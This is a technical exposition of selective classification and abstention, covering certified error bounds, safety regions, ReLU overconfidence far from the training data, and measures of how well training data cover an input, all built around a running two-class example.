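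Limiting selective risk can give a very different threshold from Chow's rule. With a maximum selective risk of 5%, the best threshold in the example is a distance of 0.17, which gives a coverage of 96%. Confidence at that distance is only 0.62, so predictions just above the threshold are wrong 38% of the time. The average error is still 5% because most accepted inputs are much farther from the boundary. Under Chow's rule with a referral cost of 0.05, no accepted input has a probability of error above 5%, so the average error is much lower.

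Raising the threshold usually lowers selective risk, but it can also raise it. If 100 accepted predictions include two errors and a stricter threshold removes 50 correct ones, the risk rises from 2% to 4%. Many statistical methods for setting thresholds assume this cannot happen. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) replaces that assumption with a stability condition, under which the chosen threshold must not depend too much on individual examples.

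### Certifying an error rate

A selective risk measured on a calibration set is only an estimate. If 20 accepted predictions are all correct, the true error rate could still be 10%, because a rule that bad would get 20 out of 20 right about 12% of the time. The Clopper–Pearson bound makes this reasoning exact. Suppose that k of the n accepted calibration examples are errors. If the true error rate were u, the chance of seeing k errors or fewer would be

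Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(n, i) uⁱ (1 − u)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i examples out of n. This chance falls as u rises. The upper bound is the value of u at which it equals δ, the accepted risk that the bound turns out too low. For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05.

With no errors, the sum reduces to (1 − u)ⁿ. Certifying an error rate of at most 5% then requires 0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which takes at least 59 accepted examples. One error raises this minimum to 93, and two errors raise it to 124.

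*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) proves that the calculation is valid even though the number of accepted examples is random. Each calibration example is either referred, accepted and correct, or accepted and wrong. Given the number of accepted examples, the number of errors among them follows a binomial distribution whose error rate is the selective risk, so the bound applies.

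A good rule can still fail the test. At a distance of 0.98, the true selective risk in the example is 0.9%, but the chance of passing with 59 accepted examples, where no errors are allowed, is only 58%. With 124 examples, where two errors are allowed, it rises to 89%. Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) use this calculation in *Available Guardrails* to plan how much data to collect. They find that if the maximum error rate is 10% and the true rate is 5%, an 80% chance of passing at 95% confidence requires 179 accepted examples.

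Designers usually compare many thresholds and keep the one that accepts the most inputs. Each comparison is another chance for a bad rule to pass by luck. The Bonferroni correction divides δ by the number of rules tested, so that the chance of one or more bounds being too low stays below δ. Gogulapati tested 315 rules together, combining five scores, 21 thresholds and three calibration set sizes. Each rule then has to pass at δ = 0.05/315, or about 0.00016, and certifying a 5% error bound when no errors are observed takes 171 accepted examples instead of 59. The designer has to fix the list of rules before looking at the calibration labels.

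Testing fewer rules reduces the number of accepted examples needed. Geifman and El-Yaniv's method, which *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) applies to identifying molecules from mass spectra, finds the threshold by binary search. With 1,000 calibration examples, the search tries at most ten thresholds, so 104 accepted examples without an error are enough. Another approach tests thresholds in a fixed order and stops at the first failure, which needs no correction for multiple tests. But *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (2026), which certifies a system that suppresses false alarms in intensive care, shows that this approach can fail if it starts with the strictest threshold. That threshold suppressed no alarms, so there was no evidence about its error rate, and the upper bound was 100%. At a 5% risk level, the procedure stopped at the first step in 15 of 18 runs.

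According to the alarm study, the bound is valid only if outcomes are independent. Alarms from the same patient tend to be similar, so 171 alarms from three patients are much weaker evidence than 171 alarms from different patients.

A low certified error rate is of little use if the system accepts almost no predictions. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) therefore certifies both a lower bound on coverage and an upper bound on selective risk.

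### Probabilistic safety regions

In some applications only one kind of error is dangerous, such as predicting that a manoeuvre is safe when it will end in a collision. A probabilistic safety region is a set of inputs that a system may treat as safe, built so that few unsafe inputs fall inside it. *Probabilistic Safety Regions Via Finite Families of Scalable Classifiers* (Carlevaro, Alamo and colleagues, 2023) constructs such regions by shifting the boundary of an ordinary two-class classifier.

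Suppose again that red means safe and blue means unsafe. The original classifier predicts "safe" when x₁ > 0. With a shift parameter ρ, it predicts "safe" when x₁ > ρ, so a larger ρ shrinks the region predicted safe. For each unsafe calibration point, the designer finds the value of ρ that would put the point on the boundary, which here is the point's first coordinate. The designer then sets ρ to the r-th largest of these values, where r is called the discarding parameter. This leaves r − 1 unsafe calibration points inside the region.

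The theorem requires that, if each of the n calibration points were an error with probability ε, the chance of r − 1 errors or fewer would be at most δ. The risk level ε is the largest acceptable probability that a new input is unsafe and inside the region. The region then meets this limit with a probability of at least 1 − δ over the random draw of the calibration set. A simpler condition that is always sufficient is

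n ≥ (7.47/ε) ln(1/δ), with r = εn/2 rounded up

For a 5% risk level and 95% confidence, the designer needs 448 calibration points, since (7.47/0.05) × ln(1/0.05) ≈ 447.6. Half of 5% of 448 is 11.2, which rounds up to r = 12, so 11 unsafe points may stay inside. In the example, ρ would typically be about 0.11. The simple condition is conservative, since the exact one would allow r = 15 with the same 448 points.

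Different classifiers give regions of different shapes. To choose among the regions from m classifiers, Carlevaro and colleagues apply the Bonferroni correction and keep the region that contains the largest number of safe calibration points.

### "Unsafe and inside" or "unsafe if inside"

The theorem uses the same binomial calculation as the Clopper–Pearson bound, but n counts all calibration points, not just the accepted ones. It therefore bounds the joint probability that an input is unsafe and inside the region. The paper describes this as the probability of being unsafe "conditioned" on being inside, but neither the theorem nor its proof bounds that conditional probability.

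The joint probability equals the share of inputs inside the region multiplied by the error rate among them. If a region holds 20% of all inputs, a guarantee that the joint probability is at most 5% allows an error rate of up to 0.05/0.20 = 25% among the inputs that the system treats as safe.

The same difference appears in the calibration data. A region that holds 20% of inputs would contain about 90 of the 448 calibration points. The theorem allows 11 of those 90 (12%) to be unsafe, while the Clopper–Pearson test for a 5% error rate would allow none. If fewer than 5% of all inputs are unsafe, a system could accept every input and still meet the joint guarantee.

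Carlevaro and colleagues tested their method on simulated vehicle platoons, lines of vehicles that drive close together under automatic control. The lead vehicle brakes, and the classifier predicts whether any vehicles will collide. The data came from 20,000 simulations that varied the number of vehicles, their speed and spacing, the braking force and the quality of communication. They tested three types of classifier with nine settings each, at risk levels of 1%, 5% and 10%, which gave 81 regions.

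The measured joint probability exceeded the risk level in 28 of the 81 cases. The highest values were 4% at the 1% level, 8% at the 5% level and 16% at the 10% level. Because r is set to about half of εn, the joint probability should be about half the risk level, so excesses this large are unlikely to be due to chance. The paper describes the relation between the risk level and the measured probability as almost linear and does not discuss the excesses.

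The error rate inside a region can be much higher still. The region with a joint probability of 8% contained 518 safe points out of 2,064 calibration points, or 25%. If the same share holds for new inputs, then out of every 100, about 25 are safe and inside the region, and 8 are inside it and end in a collision. The error rate inside is therefore 8 out of 33, or about 24%. The best result at the 5% level was a region with 953 safe points and a joint probability of 3%, for which the same calculation gives an error rate of about 6%.

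### Conformal safety regions

Conformal prediction gives each input a set of plausible labels instead of a single label. It needs a score that measures how badly a label fits an input. In the example, the score can be the input's distance from the boundary, positive if the input is on the wrong side for that label and negative if it is on the right side. The designer computes the score of the correct label for every calibration example and chooses one of the highest scores as the cut-off. With 99 examples and an error level of 5%, the cut-off is the 95th smallest score. The prediction set for a new input contains every label that scores no higher than the cut-off.

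If the new input comes from the same source as the calibration examples, the score of its correct label is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95, in which case the prediction set contains the correct label. This 95% is an average over both calibration sets and inputs. With 99 examples, the actual probability for a particular calibration set typically differs from 95% by about two percentage points.

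With a large calibration set, the cut-off in the example is about 0.145. A is only 0.1 from the boundary, so its set contains both labels and a system would refer it. The sets for B, C and D contain only the label red. If the error level were 10%, the cut-off would be about −0.22, and inputs within 0.22 of the boundary would get an empty set.

*Conformal Predictions for Probabilistically Robust Scalable Machine Learning Classification* (Carlevaro, Alamo and colleagues, 2024) defines a conformal safety region as the set of inputs whose prediction set contains only the safe label. In the example, this is the region where x₁ > 0.145. The paper shows that if the score comes from the shift parameter, the region is again the classifier's safe region with a shifted boundary, except possibly for points exactly on that boundary.

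This theorem also limits the joint probability that an input is unsafe and falls inside the region. The prediction set of any such input lacks the correct label, which happens for at most 5% of all inputs. This limit stays at 5% of all inputs even if the region is small. In the example, 96% of inputs get a single label, so errors on 5% of all inputs would amount to 5.2% of those with a single label. If only 20% of inputs got a single label, up to 25% of those labels could be wrong.

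The 2024 paper tested the method on detecting tunnelling in network traffic, a way of hiding data in requests to the internet's address system. The data had 10,000 examples, each with 12 features describing the sizes of requests and answers and the time between them. For error levels from 5% to 50%, the average error stayed within the limit for all three classifiers, but the error within each class could differ from that average. A support vector machine, which sets the boundary to leave the widest gap between the classes, made fewer errors on tunnels than on ordinary traffic. A classifier that encloses one class in a sphere made more errors on tunnels, and the difference between its two error rates grew as the error level rose.

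*Safe and Efficient Social Navigation through Explainable Safety Regions* (Toscano-Duran, Gonzalez-Diaz and colleagues, 2025) compares both kinds of region at a risk level of 10%, using 10,000 simulations of 20 robots crossing each other's paths. A support vector machine used four statistics about how evenly the robots were spread out to predict whether a simulation was free of collisions. The paper presents the guarantee as a limit on the error rate inside the region, but the theorems do not provide that limit. It reports the false-positive rate, which is the share of the simulations with collisions that fall inside the region. The reported accuracies imply that about 60% of the test simulations were free of collisions, which is enough to calculate the other two quantities.

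| Region | False-positive rate | Collision and inside | Collision rate inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic | 11.9% | 4.8% | 9.6% |
| Conformal | 16.9% | 6.8% | 11.8% |

Both regions meet the 10% limit on the joint probability, and the probabilistic region's value is close to half the risk level, as expected. But the conformal region would fail the limit the paper describes, because 11.8% of the simulations inside it had a collision.

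### Average and local guarantees

A Clopper–Pearson certificate limits an average over accepted inputs, and the two region theorems limit an average over all inputs. A local guarantee would limit the probability of error at each accepted input. Carlevaro, Alamo and colleagues (2025), in *Exact characterization of ε-Safe Decision Regions for exponential family distributions*, study regions of this kind, which contain every input whose probability of being safe is at least 1 − ε. They prove that, for a broad family of distributions including the Gaussian, changing ε or the overall share of safe inputs only adds a constant, in log-odds, to the function that defines the boundary.

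In the example, a 5% limit gives the region x₁ ≥ 0.98, the same threshold as Chow's rule. If only 10% of inputs were safe instead of half, the threshold would move to 1.71. But the guarantee depends on knowing the distributions. C is inside the region because the formula assumes the clouds remain Gaussian at a height of 12.

The average guarantees need no such assumption about the shape of the data, but they cover only inputs from the same source as the calibration set. The calibration set can come from a different source than the training data, so a designer can collect it where the system will be used.

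Even then, a certified system can always fail in a small region. Suppose a sparse pocket contains 1% of accepted inputs and every prediction there is wrong. If the selective risk elsewhere is 0.9%, as in the example, the overall error rate is 1.9%. With 500 accepted calibration examples, the Clopper–Pearson test for a 5% error rate allows up to 16 errors, and this system would make about ten. It would pass about 98% of the time, and the certificate would be correct because the overall error rate is below 5%.

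Varshney argues that for a medical system used on only a handful of patients, the maximum error matters more than the average. Designers can better control the maximum error by certifying groups of inputs separately, but this takes a lot of data. In the calculation by Priye and colleagues, where one group needed 179 accepted examples, fifty groups need 450 each. If the true error rate is 9% instead of 5%, close to the 10% limit, each group needs 13,407. A designer who wanted to certify the pocket on its own at 5% would need at least 59 accepted examples from it, or about 5,900 in total, and would have to know where the pocket is. The certificate for C, where the two clouds almost never produce a point, would be the same under the straight rule and the flipped rule.

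## Why the margin misleads where training data are scarce

B and C have the same margin, but calibration examples test only the prediction at B. Whether the margin at C is informative depends on what determined the boundary's position.

### How assumptions set the distance

Varshney objects to relying on the margin everywhere because training picks a rule with a low average error on the training examples. Moving the boundary within a region without training examples doesn't change this error, so the boundary's position there is determined by inductive bias, the assumptions the learning method uses to generalize beyond its data. The distance to the boundary depends on the same assumptions, so a large distance is not evidence that they are right.

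The prediction at C depends mainly on the assumption that the boundary is straight. Suppose the designer fits a line to 1,000 random points by logistic regression, a standard method for linear classifiers. Across training sets, the line's horizontal position has a standard deviation of about 0.05 at height 0 and 0.57 at height 12. C falls on the blue side for only about 0.4% of training sets, but this figure doesn't account for boundaries that bend above the data.

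A different small change to the assumptions reverses the correct prediction at D, even though the margin there is 12 and the straight and flipped rules agree. Suppose one blue input in 100,000 comes from a wider cloud with the same centre as the other blue inputs and a standard deviation of 10. A training set with 500 blue points has a 99.5% chance of containing none of these. These inputs change the probability of red at B by about one part in ten million. At D, however, points from the red cloud are so rare that almost every input comes from the wide blue cloud, so the correct prediction is blue. Red is now the better prediction only within about 5.7 units of the red centre, which excludes both C and D. The classifier's stated chance of error at D, 2 × 10⁻¹⁶, depends entirely on how fast the tails of a Gaussian distribution thin out.

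### Why ReLU networks become more confident far away

Many neural networks are built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that, for almost every input x, the confidence of such a network at αx tends to 1 as the factor α grows and αx moves straight away from the origin.

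A ReLU network is piecewise linear because each class score is a linear function of the input wherever the same units are switched on. There are finitely many on-off patterns, so the input space splits into finitely many regions with flat sides. Each region is convex, meaning that a straight line between two of its points stays inside it, so the path αx cannot leave a region and come back. As α grows, the path therefore crosses finitely many regions and then stays in the last one.

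In that last region, the score of class k is v_k·x + a_k, where the weights v_k and the constant a_k no longer change. The gap between the top class k and a rival class l is

α(v_k − v_l)·x + (a_k − a_l)

The first term grows in proportion to α and the second stays fixed, so the gap grows without limit. The confidence is 1/(1 + Σ e^(−gap)), summed over all the rival classes, so it tends to 1.

The linear classifier in the example has a single region. Multiplying the coordinates of A by 23 moves it to (2.3, 0) and raises its confidence from 0.574 to 0.999. The word "almost" is needed because some paths, such as the one straight up from the origin, run along the boundary and keep a confidence of 0.5. The theorem also requires that no two classes have identical weights in the outer region. A ReLU network that computed 3x₁ between x₁ = −1 and x₁ = 1 and stayed constant outside that range would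 break this condition, and its confidence would never exceed 0.953. Hein and colleagues can hardly imagine ordinary training producing such a network.

Rescaling the softmax does not solve the problem. Dividing all scores by a constant T divides the gap by T, but the gap still grows without limit, so confidence still approaches 1, only farther along the path. With T = 10, confidence in the example falls to 0.61 at B and 0.973 at D. A threshold of 0.9 would then refer B, which has hundreds of training points around it, and accept D. Any confidence threshold has this weakness, because it refers the inputs with the lowest confidence, and the inputs far from the training data have the highest.

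### A classifier whose confidence fades with distance

Hein and colleagues contrast this with radial basis function (RBF) networks, in which every training point contributes to the class scores and its contribution fades with distance. The score of class k is

f_k(x) = Σ α_kl e^(−γ‖x − x_l‖²)

where the sum runs over the training points x_l, the α_kl are learned weights, and γ sets how fast the contributions fade. Far from all training points every score is close to zero, so the softmax divides the probability almost evenly among the classes.

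Their second theorem shows how far is far enough. Let r be the distance from x to the nearest training point and K the number of classes. For each pair of classes, add up the absolute differences between their weights over all training points, and call the largest of these sums α. Every class probability is then within ε of 1/K if

r² ≥ (1/γ) ln(α / ln(1 + Kε))

With two classes, γ = 1, α = 10 and ε = 0.05, an input more than √(ln(10 / ln 1.1)) ≈ 2.16 units from every training point has a confidence of at most 0.55. The nearest training points are about 9 units from C and 7.5 from D, so a system with a confidence threshold of 0.9 would refer both. The weights have little influence on this distance, since raising α from 10 to 1,000 extends it only to 3.04.

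The choice of γ has much more influence, and it is itself an assumption about how far from a training example that example remains informative. With γ = 0.01, the distance in the theorem becomes 21.6 units and the guarantee no longer covers C or D. The theorem also concerns confidence, not accuracy, so an RBF network would have low confidence at D even if the straight rule were true everywhere. Hein and colleagues called a similar guarantee for neural networks an important open problem, which later work on distance-aware networks took up.

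### Confidence on foreign images and noise

Hein and colleagues also trained networks on four image collections and measured their average confidence on images from other sources. They then repeated the training with a change meant to lower that confidence. In the table, MNIST contains handwritten digits, EMNIST handwritten letters and SVHN photographed house numbers. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10, but its 100 classes don't overlap with CIFAR-10's.

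| Trained on | Tested on | Confidence, ordinary training | Confidence, altered training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | MNIST | 0.991 | 0.986 |
| MNIST | EMNIST | 0.821 | 0.752 |
| MNIST | Noise | 0.463 | 0.100 |
| SVHN | SVHN | 0.980 | 0.978 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.732 | 0.435 |
| SVHN | Noise | 0.720 | 0.100 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 0.949 | 0.948 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.800 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.764 | 0.764 |
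| CIFAR-10 | Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 |

After ordinary training, average confidence was lower on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones, but still far above 0.1, the value for an even split among ten classes. Confidence on the two groups also overlapped considerably. A threshold that accepts 95% of the CIFAR-10 test images also accepts 78% of the house numbers, all of which the network assigns to a class such as "ship" or "horse".

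In the altered training, half of each batch consists of noise images. An adversarial search looks near each one for the variant on which the network is most confident, and the training penalises that confidence. Without the search, the penalty still lowered confidence on ordinary noise. But on noise altered to raise confidence, the CIFAR-10 network's average confidence was 0.985 without the search and 0.112 with it. The error rate on CIFAR-10 test images hardly changed, at 8.4% instead of 8.9%.

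Training on noise worked best on images very unlike the training set. Afterward, the threshold that accepts 95% of CIFAR-10 images accepted 12% of the house numbers, but it still accepted 71% of the CIFAR-100 photographs, compared with 72% before. The noise covers only part of the space that has no training data, and photographs of unfamiliar objects lie in a different part. Training on noise also does not remove the effect that the theorem describes. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network reached 99.9% confidence on random noise when the pixel values were multiplied by a median factor of 8.1. The network trained on noise still reached that confidence, but at a median factor of 45.

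### Inputs that cannot grow without limit

The theorem needs inputs that can grow indefinitely, but pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so Hein and colleagues acknowledge that it does not apply directly to images. To test how much this matters, they scaled up noise images as before and then forced the pixel values back into the permitted range. The ordinary networks still had more than 95% confidence on at least 98.7% of the resulting images. After the altered training, the share was between 0% and 50%, depending on the dataset. Networks can therefore make confident predictions far from the data even within the pixel limits, at least on inputs constructed to produce them.

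Some evidence points in the opposite direction for images that nobody has constructed in this way. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that as inputs become less like the training data, a network's output often drifts towards a constant close to the best prediction possible without looking at the input. For a classifier, this prediction is the share of each class in the training labels, or fifty-fifty in the example. They measured how much new inputs differed from the training inputs by training a small model to tell the two sets apart. Across eight datasets of images and text, predictions came closer to the constant as the sets became easier to tell apart.

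Kang and colleagues attribute the drift to the layers' weights, which respond mainly to the few directions in which training inputs vary. Features of unfamiliar inputs line up less well with these directions, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer until the output depends mostly on the network's fixed constants. This is compatible with the theorem, which concerns inputs that grow without limit. In the running example, moving up from B to C leaves x₁ unchanged, so the signal neither grows nor shrinks and confidence stays at 0.989.

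A designer can take advantage of the drift by choosing what the network predicts. Kang and colleagues trained a network to predict the reward for each possible action, which was +1 for naming the correct class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, a blind guess earns 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 on average, so a network that falls back on the average rewards will abstain. Their network abstained more often as the images became less familiar. However, the drift is only a tendency. It failed on adversarial inputs, for example, and Kang and colleagues cannot yet say when it is reliable. It can also be far from complete. The average confidence on the house numbers in the table above was 0.80, which is much closer to 0.949 than to 0.1.

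A network's design also affects how its output behaves far from the training data. Layer normalisation rescales a layer's values to a standard mean and spread, so a network that uses it is no longer piecewise linear. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, studied infinitely wide networks trained to minimise squared error. Without layer normalisation, some training sets lead to outputs that grow without limit. With one such layer anywhere in the network, the expected output stays within a fixed bound for every input. Transformers, the design behind most large models, contain many of these layers. But a bounded output can still give high confidence. If the score gap levelled off at 4.5, the network's confidence would stay at 0.989 however far the input was from the training data.

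### Large pretrained networks

Most of these experiments used small networks trained from scratch. Newer image classifiers, which learn from very large collections before specialising, can be less overconfident. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three recent designs (ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT) with three older ones on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The recent networks were underconfident on familiar images. On corrupted or unusually difficult images, all six networks became more confident relative to their accuracy. The older ones became extremely overconfident, while the recent ones were close to calibrated or slightly overconfident.

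Recalibrating these networks on familiar images removes their underconfidence, and they then become overconfident when the images change. At the highest level of corruption, EVA's expected calibration error was 0.034 higher with softmax rescaling than without it.

Results from satellite images are much worse. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 image encoders, nearly all pretrained, by fitting a linear classifier to each one's features, then adding simulated cloud and other disturbances to the test images. Under the heaviest cloud, average accuracy fell to 0.15, yet a system that refers low-confidence cases would have accepted nearly everything. Thick cloud hides the ground, so accuracy has to fall, but confidence should have fallen with it. Neither rescaling the softmax nor averaging several models fixed this. A Gaussian-process classifier roughly halved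 the calibration error under severe cloud but tripled it on clear images.

Pretraining on satellite images did not improve calibration. On two datasets where all encoders received the same colour channels, calibration error on clear images was about 0.02 both for encoders pretrained on satellite images and for those pretrained on ordinary photographs. Under the heaviest cloud, it rose to 0.44 for the satellite encoders and 0.25 for the others. The satellite encoders' features changed less when cloud appeared, although they lost just as much information about the class. An input whose features barely change keeps its margin and stays near the training examples in feature space, so measuring data support there might miss the problem too.

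*A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) gives a geometric reason why some changes do not affect confidence. At any input, softmax confidence rises fastest in one direction of feature space, and small movements at right angles to that direction leave it unchanged. A vision transformer with 768 features has 767 such directions in which confidence stays the same. In the example, height is the direction that leaves confidence unchanged, and it is also what separates C from B.

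One study combined a classifier's confidence with a score for how typical an input's features are of its predicted class. Across five networks and many kinds of altered images, the combination ranked correct predictions above errors at least as well as confidence alone in 382 of 385 comparisons. However, the confidence already contained most of the features' information about errors, and the improvement could be tiny. For two versions of one network, the chance of ranking a correct prediction above an error rose by 0.42 and 0.08 percentage points. Gains were larger on natural changes, such as unusual photographs or artistic renditions, than on artificial corruption.

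Vision-language models, which answer written questions about images, may have been trained on almost any kind of picture, so it is hard to tell which inputs are unlike their training data. *OODBench* (2026) reports that all the large models it tested did markedly worse on its hardest set of unusual images, but that result concerns accuracy, not confidence. Wang and Nalisnick (2025), in *Are vision language models robust to uncertain inputs?*, tested models from 2024 and early 2025 and found that the models often named a class even when the image was unrecognisable or belonged to none of the classes. Larger and newer models did so less often, and allowing models to answer "unknown" helped a great deal on everyday images.

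Permission to abstain helped less in specialised fields. When Wang and Nalisnick mixed drawings of random lines with heart traces, GPT-4o mini rejected every drawing, but its reported precision implies that it also rejected about 890 of the 1,000 genuine traces. Models were less accurate on galaxy photographs that human annotators disagreed about more, but their answers were no less consistent, and permission to abstain made little difference. Wang and Nalisnick attribute this to the models' lack of specialised knowledge.

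### Searching for confident errors

Confident errors are hard to find by ordinary checking, because people usually look where the classifier is unsure. For *Beat the Machine* (2011), Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost paid people to look for such errors in classifiers that screened web pages for advertisers, flagging hate speech and adult content. Fewer than one page in 1,000 contains hate speech, so if a classifier misses 5% of those pages, a checker who samples at random has to read about 20,000 pages to find one miss.

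Participants submitted web addresses and earned up to 50 cents for each one the classifier got wrong, with larger payments when it had been more confident. At first, participants waited up to several hours for a result. Attenberg and colleagues then showed the classifier's output immediately, but participants mostly submitted harmless pages that the classifier had flagged as offensive, since these were easier to find. Attenberg and colleagues therefore created a separate task for finding offensive pages that the classifier had missed.

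They compared the results with the usual method of sampling equally from each level of confidence.

| Classifier | Errors among sampled pages | Errors among submitted pages |
|---|---|---|
| Adult content | 16% | More than 25% |
| Hate speech | 9% | 27% |

The errors from sampling were mostly close to the decision boundary, but a quarter of the errors that participants found were offensive pages that the classifier had rated harmless with 100% confidence. Attenberg and colleagues trained a new model only on the errors that participants had found, to test whether these were isolated cases. The model separated offensive from harmless pages well, which suggests that the original classifiers had missed whole areas of content. It did poorly on the errors from sampling, so the two methods had found different problems.

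Varshney cites this work as a reason to avoid the usual referral rule in sparse regions. It shows that a classifier can make systematic errors even when the margin is large, and such errors are plausible for rare varieties of hate speech. But Attenberg and colleagues did not measure how many training examples lay near each error, so scarcity is a likely but unproven explanation. The percentages also come from pages that people chose in order to fool a classifier, so they don't measure the error rate in ordinary use.

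Later projects gave searchers more guidance or opened the search to the public. *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* describes a method that learns simple rules for when a model makes confident predictions. Workers then see a rule and try to find a case that contradicts it. *Adversarial Test Set for Image Classification* reports on a public contest in 2020 that rewarded participants for finding photographs that image classifiers got wrong.

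### When a model is right far from its data

A prediction with no training examples nearby can still be correct. In one test, Ziomek and colleagues trained networks on points from a straight line, a parabola and a sine wave. Outside the range of the training points, networks without layer normalisation, whose outputs are unbounded, continued the local trend in a straight line, while those with it soon levelled off. If the true relationship continues as a straight line, the unbounded networks extrapolate better. For the sine wave, their predictions move further and further from the true values. A designer who knows from physics that a relationship is linear has good reason to trust the extrapolation, but that knowledge comes from outside the training set.

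How much the margin at C is worth therefore depends on how far the designer trusts the straight rule there. Suppose she gives it probability q and the flipped rule probability 1 − q. If p is the classifier's confidence in red, the overall probability of red is

qp + (1 − q)(1 − p)

With q = 0.9, the probability at C is 0.89. At the same height, it approaches 0.9 as the margin grows but never exceeds it, whatever confidence the classifier reports. With q = 0.5, the probability is 0.5 at every margin, so Varshney's description of the distance as "fairly meaningless" is, if anything, an understatement. At B the two rules agree, so the probability is 0.989 for any q.

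## Measuring how well the training data cover an input

To accept B and refer C, a system needs to measure data support as well as the margin. Several measures of support exist, and all can tell B from C in the two coordinates of the running example. On images they often disagree, and each depends on the space in which the designer measures distance.

### Distance to the k-th nearest training example

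The simplest measure is the distance from an input x to its k-th nearest training example x₍ₖ₎:

rₖ(x) = ‖x − x₍ₖ₎‖

To turn this distance into a density, divide the share of training examples that it encloses, k/n, by the area of the circle with that radius. In two dimensions, this gives

density ≈ k / (nπrₖ²)

With 1,000 training points and the tenth neighbour at a distance of 0.5, the density is 10/(1,000 × π × 0.25), or about 0.013. That density is typical of an input 1.9 units from the centre of the red cloud. At B the tenth neighbour is usually 0.2 away, so the density is about 0.08. At C the tenth neighbour is about 9.9 away, so the density is about 0.00003.

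The density figure for C shows that C is far from the data, but it is a poor estimate of how rare such inputs are. The estimate falls only as the inverse square of the distance, whereas the true density, if the clouds are Gaussian, falls much faster and is about 4 × 10⁻³³ at C.

### Distance to a class centre

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input is from the centre of a class, relative to how widely the class spreads in that direction. Its square is

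d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

where μ is the average of the class's training examples and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together. The usual version computes one covariance matrix for all classes and takes the distance to the nearest centre.

In the example, both clouds have unit variance in every direction, so this distance equals the ordinary distance. B is 0 from the red centre and C is 12 from it. About 95% of the points in a class lie within 2.45 of its centre, so a threshold at that distance would accept B and refer C. If the heights of the red points had a standard deviation of 6 instead of 1, C would be 2 from the centre by this measure.

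| Input | Margin (distance to boundary) | Distance to tenth neighbour | Distance to nearest class centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | about 0.25 | 1.4 |
| B | 1.5 | about 0.2 | 0 |
| C | 1.5 | about 9.9 | 12 |
| D | 12 | about 8.5 | 10.5 |

The margin at C depends on the difference between its squared distances to the two centres, which are 144 and 153. The height adds 144 to both, so it increases C's distance from each centre without changing the margin.

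This measure needs little storage, but it assumes that each class forms a single cluster. If a class consisted of two separate clusters, its centre would lie in the gap between them, and an input at that centre would get a distance of 0 even though no training example was nearby.

### Kernel density and partition scores

A kernel density estimate makes no such assumption. It places a small bump on each training example and adds up the bumps at the input. With Gaussian bumps of width h, called the bandwidth, n examples and d features, the estimate is

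p(x) = 1/(n(2πh²)^(d/2)) Σ exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / 2h²)

Kotelevskii, Artemenkov and colleagues (2022), in *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network*, use this estimate to measure epistemic uncertainty. They estimate the probability of each class from the labels of nearby examples, giving closer examples more weight. With two classes, the variance of the error in these probabilities is proportional to η(1 − η)/(n p(x)), where η is the probability of one of the classes. Their measure of epistemic uncertainty is proportional to the square root of this variance, so it doubles when the density falls to a quarter.

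The numerator can make the estimated uncertainty too low far from the data. To save time, the method uses only the nearest neighbours. At D the ten nearest training points are all red, so the estimate of η is 1 and the formula gives an epistemic uncertainty of zero. The density alone would correctly flag D as far from the training data.

A fourth approach divides the feature space into boxes and scores each box by how well training examples fill it. Gu and Easwaran (2019), in *Towards Safe Machine Learning for CPS*, build the boxes with a decision tree, which splits the space on one feature at a time. The tree tries to separate the training examples from imaginary points spread evenly over the space, and it stops splitting when the examples in a box are spread about evenly too. A box with m training examples gets the score

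S = Σ fᵢ × m / (m + sᵢE)

where the sum runs over the features, fᵢ is the importance of feature i, and sᵢ is the box's side length as a share of the feature's full range. Gu and Easwaran set E to the number of training examples divided by the number of features, which is 500 in the example. Take a box around B that covers 20% of the range of each feature and contains about 150 points. If the importances add up to 1, its score is 150/(150 + 100) = 0.6. A box of the same size in the corner of the data, with two points, scores 0.02.

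People can read the boxes as simple rules and see where to collect more data. In a test on breast cancer diagnosis, Gu and Easwaran examined predictions that a neural network made with at least 0.8 confidence. The network was right in 91.6% of cases from boxes that scored at least 0.2 and in 82.1% of the rest, although its average confidence was almost the same in both groups. On a robot navigation task, similar comparisons showed differences in accuracy of only 0.4 to 1.2 percentage points. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, a 2026 paper, applies a related idea to the features inside a neural network and checks whether an input falls inside boxes that cover the training data.

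### Scaling, neighbours and bandwidth

Each measure has settings that can change how well the training data appear to cover an input. The scale of the features matters most for nearest neighbours. Suppose a data file records the first coordinate in metres and the height in kilometres. The heights of the training points then differ by only a few thousandths, and C is 0.012 above B. The tenth nearest neighbour is about 0.025 from B and 0.028 from C, so the data appear to cover both almost equally well. Standardising the features fixes this. The Mahalanobis distance is unaffected because the covariance matrix changes with the units.

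Weighting features by importance is another form of scaling. Gu and Easwaran point out that an irrelevant feature can make a well-covered region look sparse, and they take the weights from a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. In the example, height would get almost no weight from a random forest, so the tree would rarely split on it and C could land in the same box as B. Grouping them is right under the straight rule but wrong under the flipped rule.

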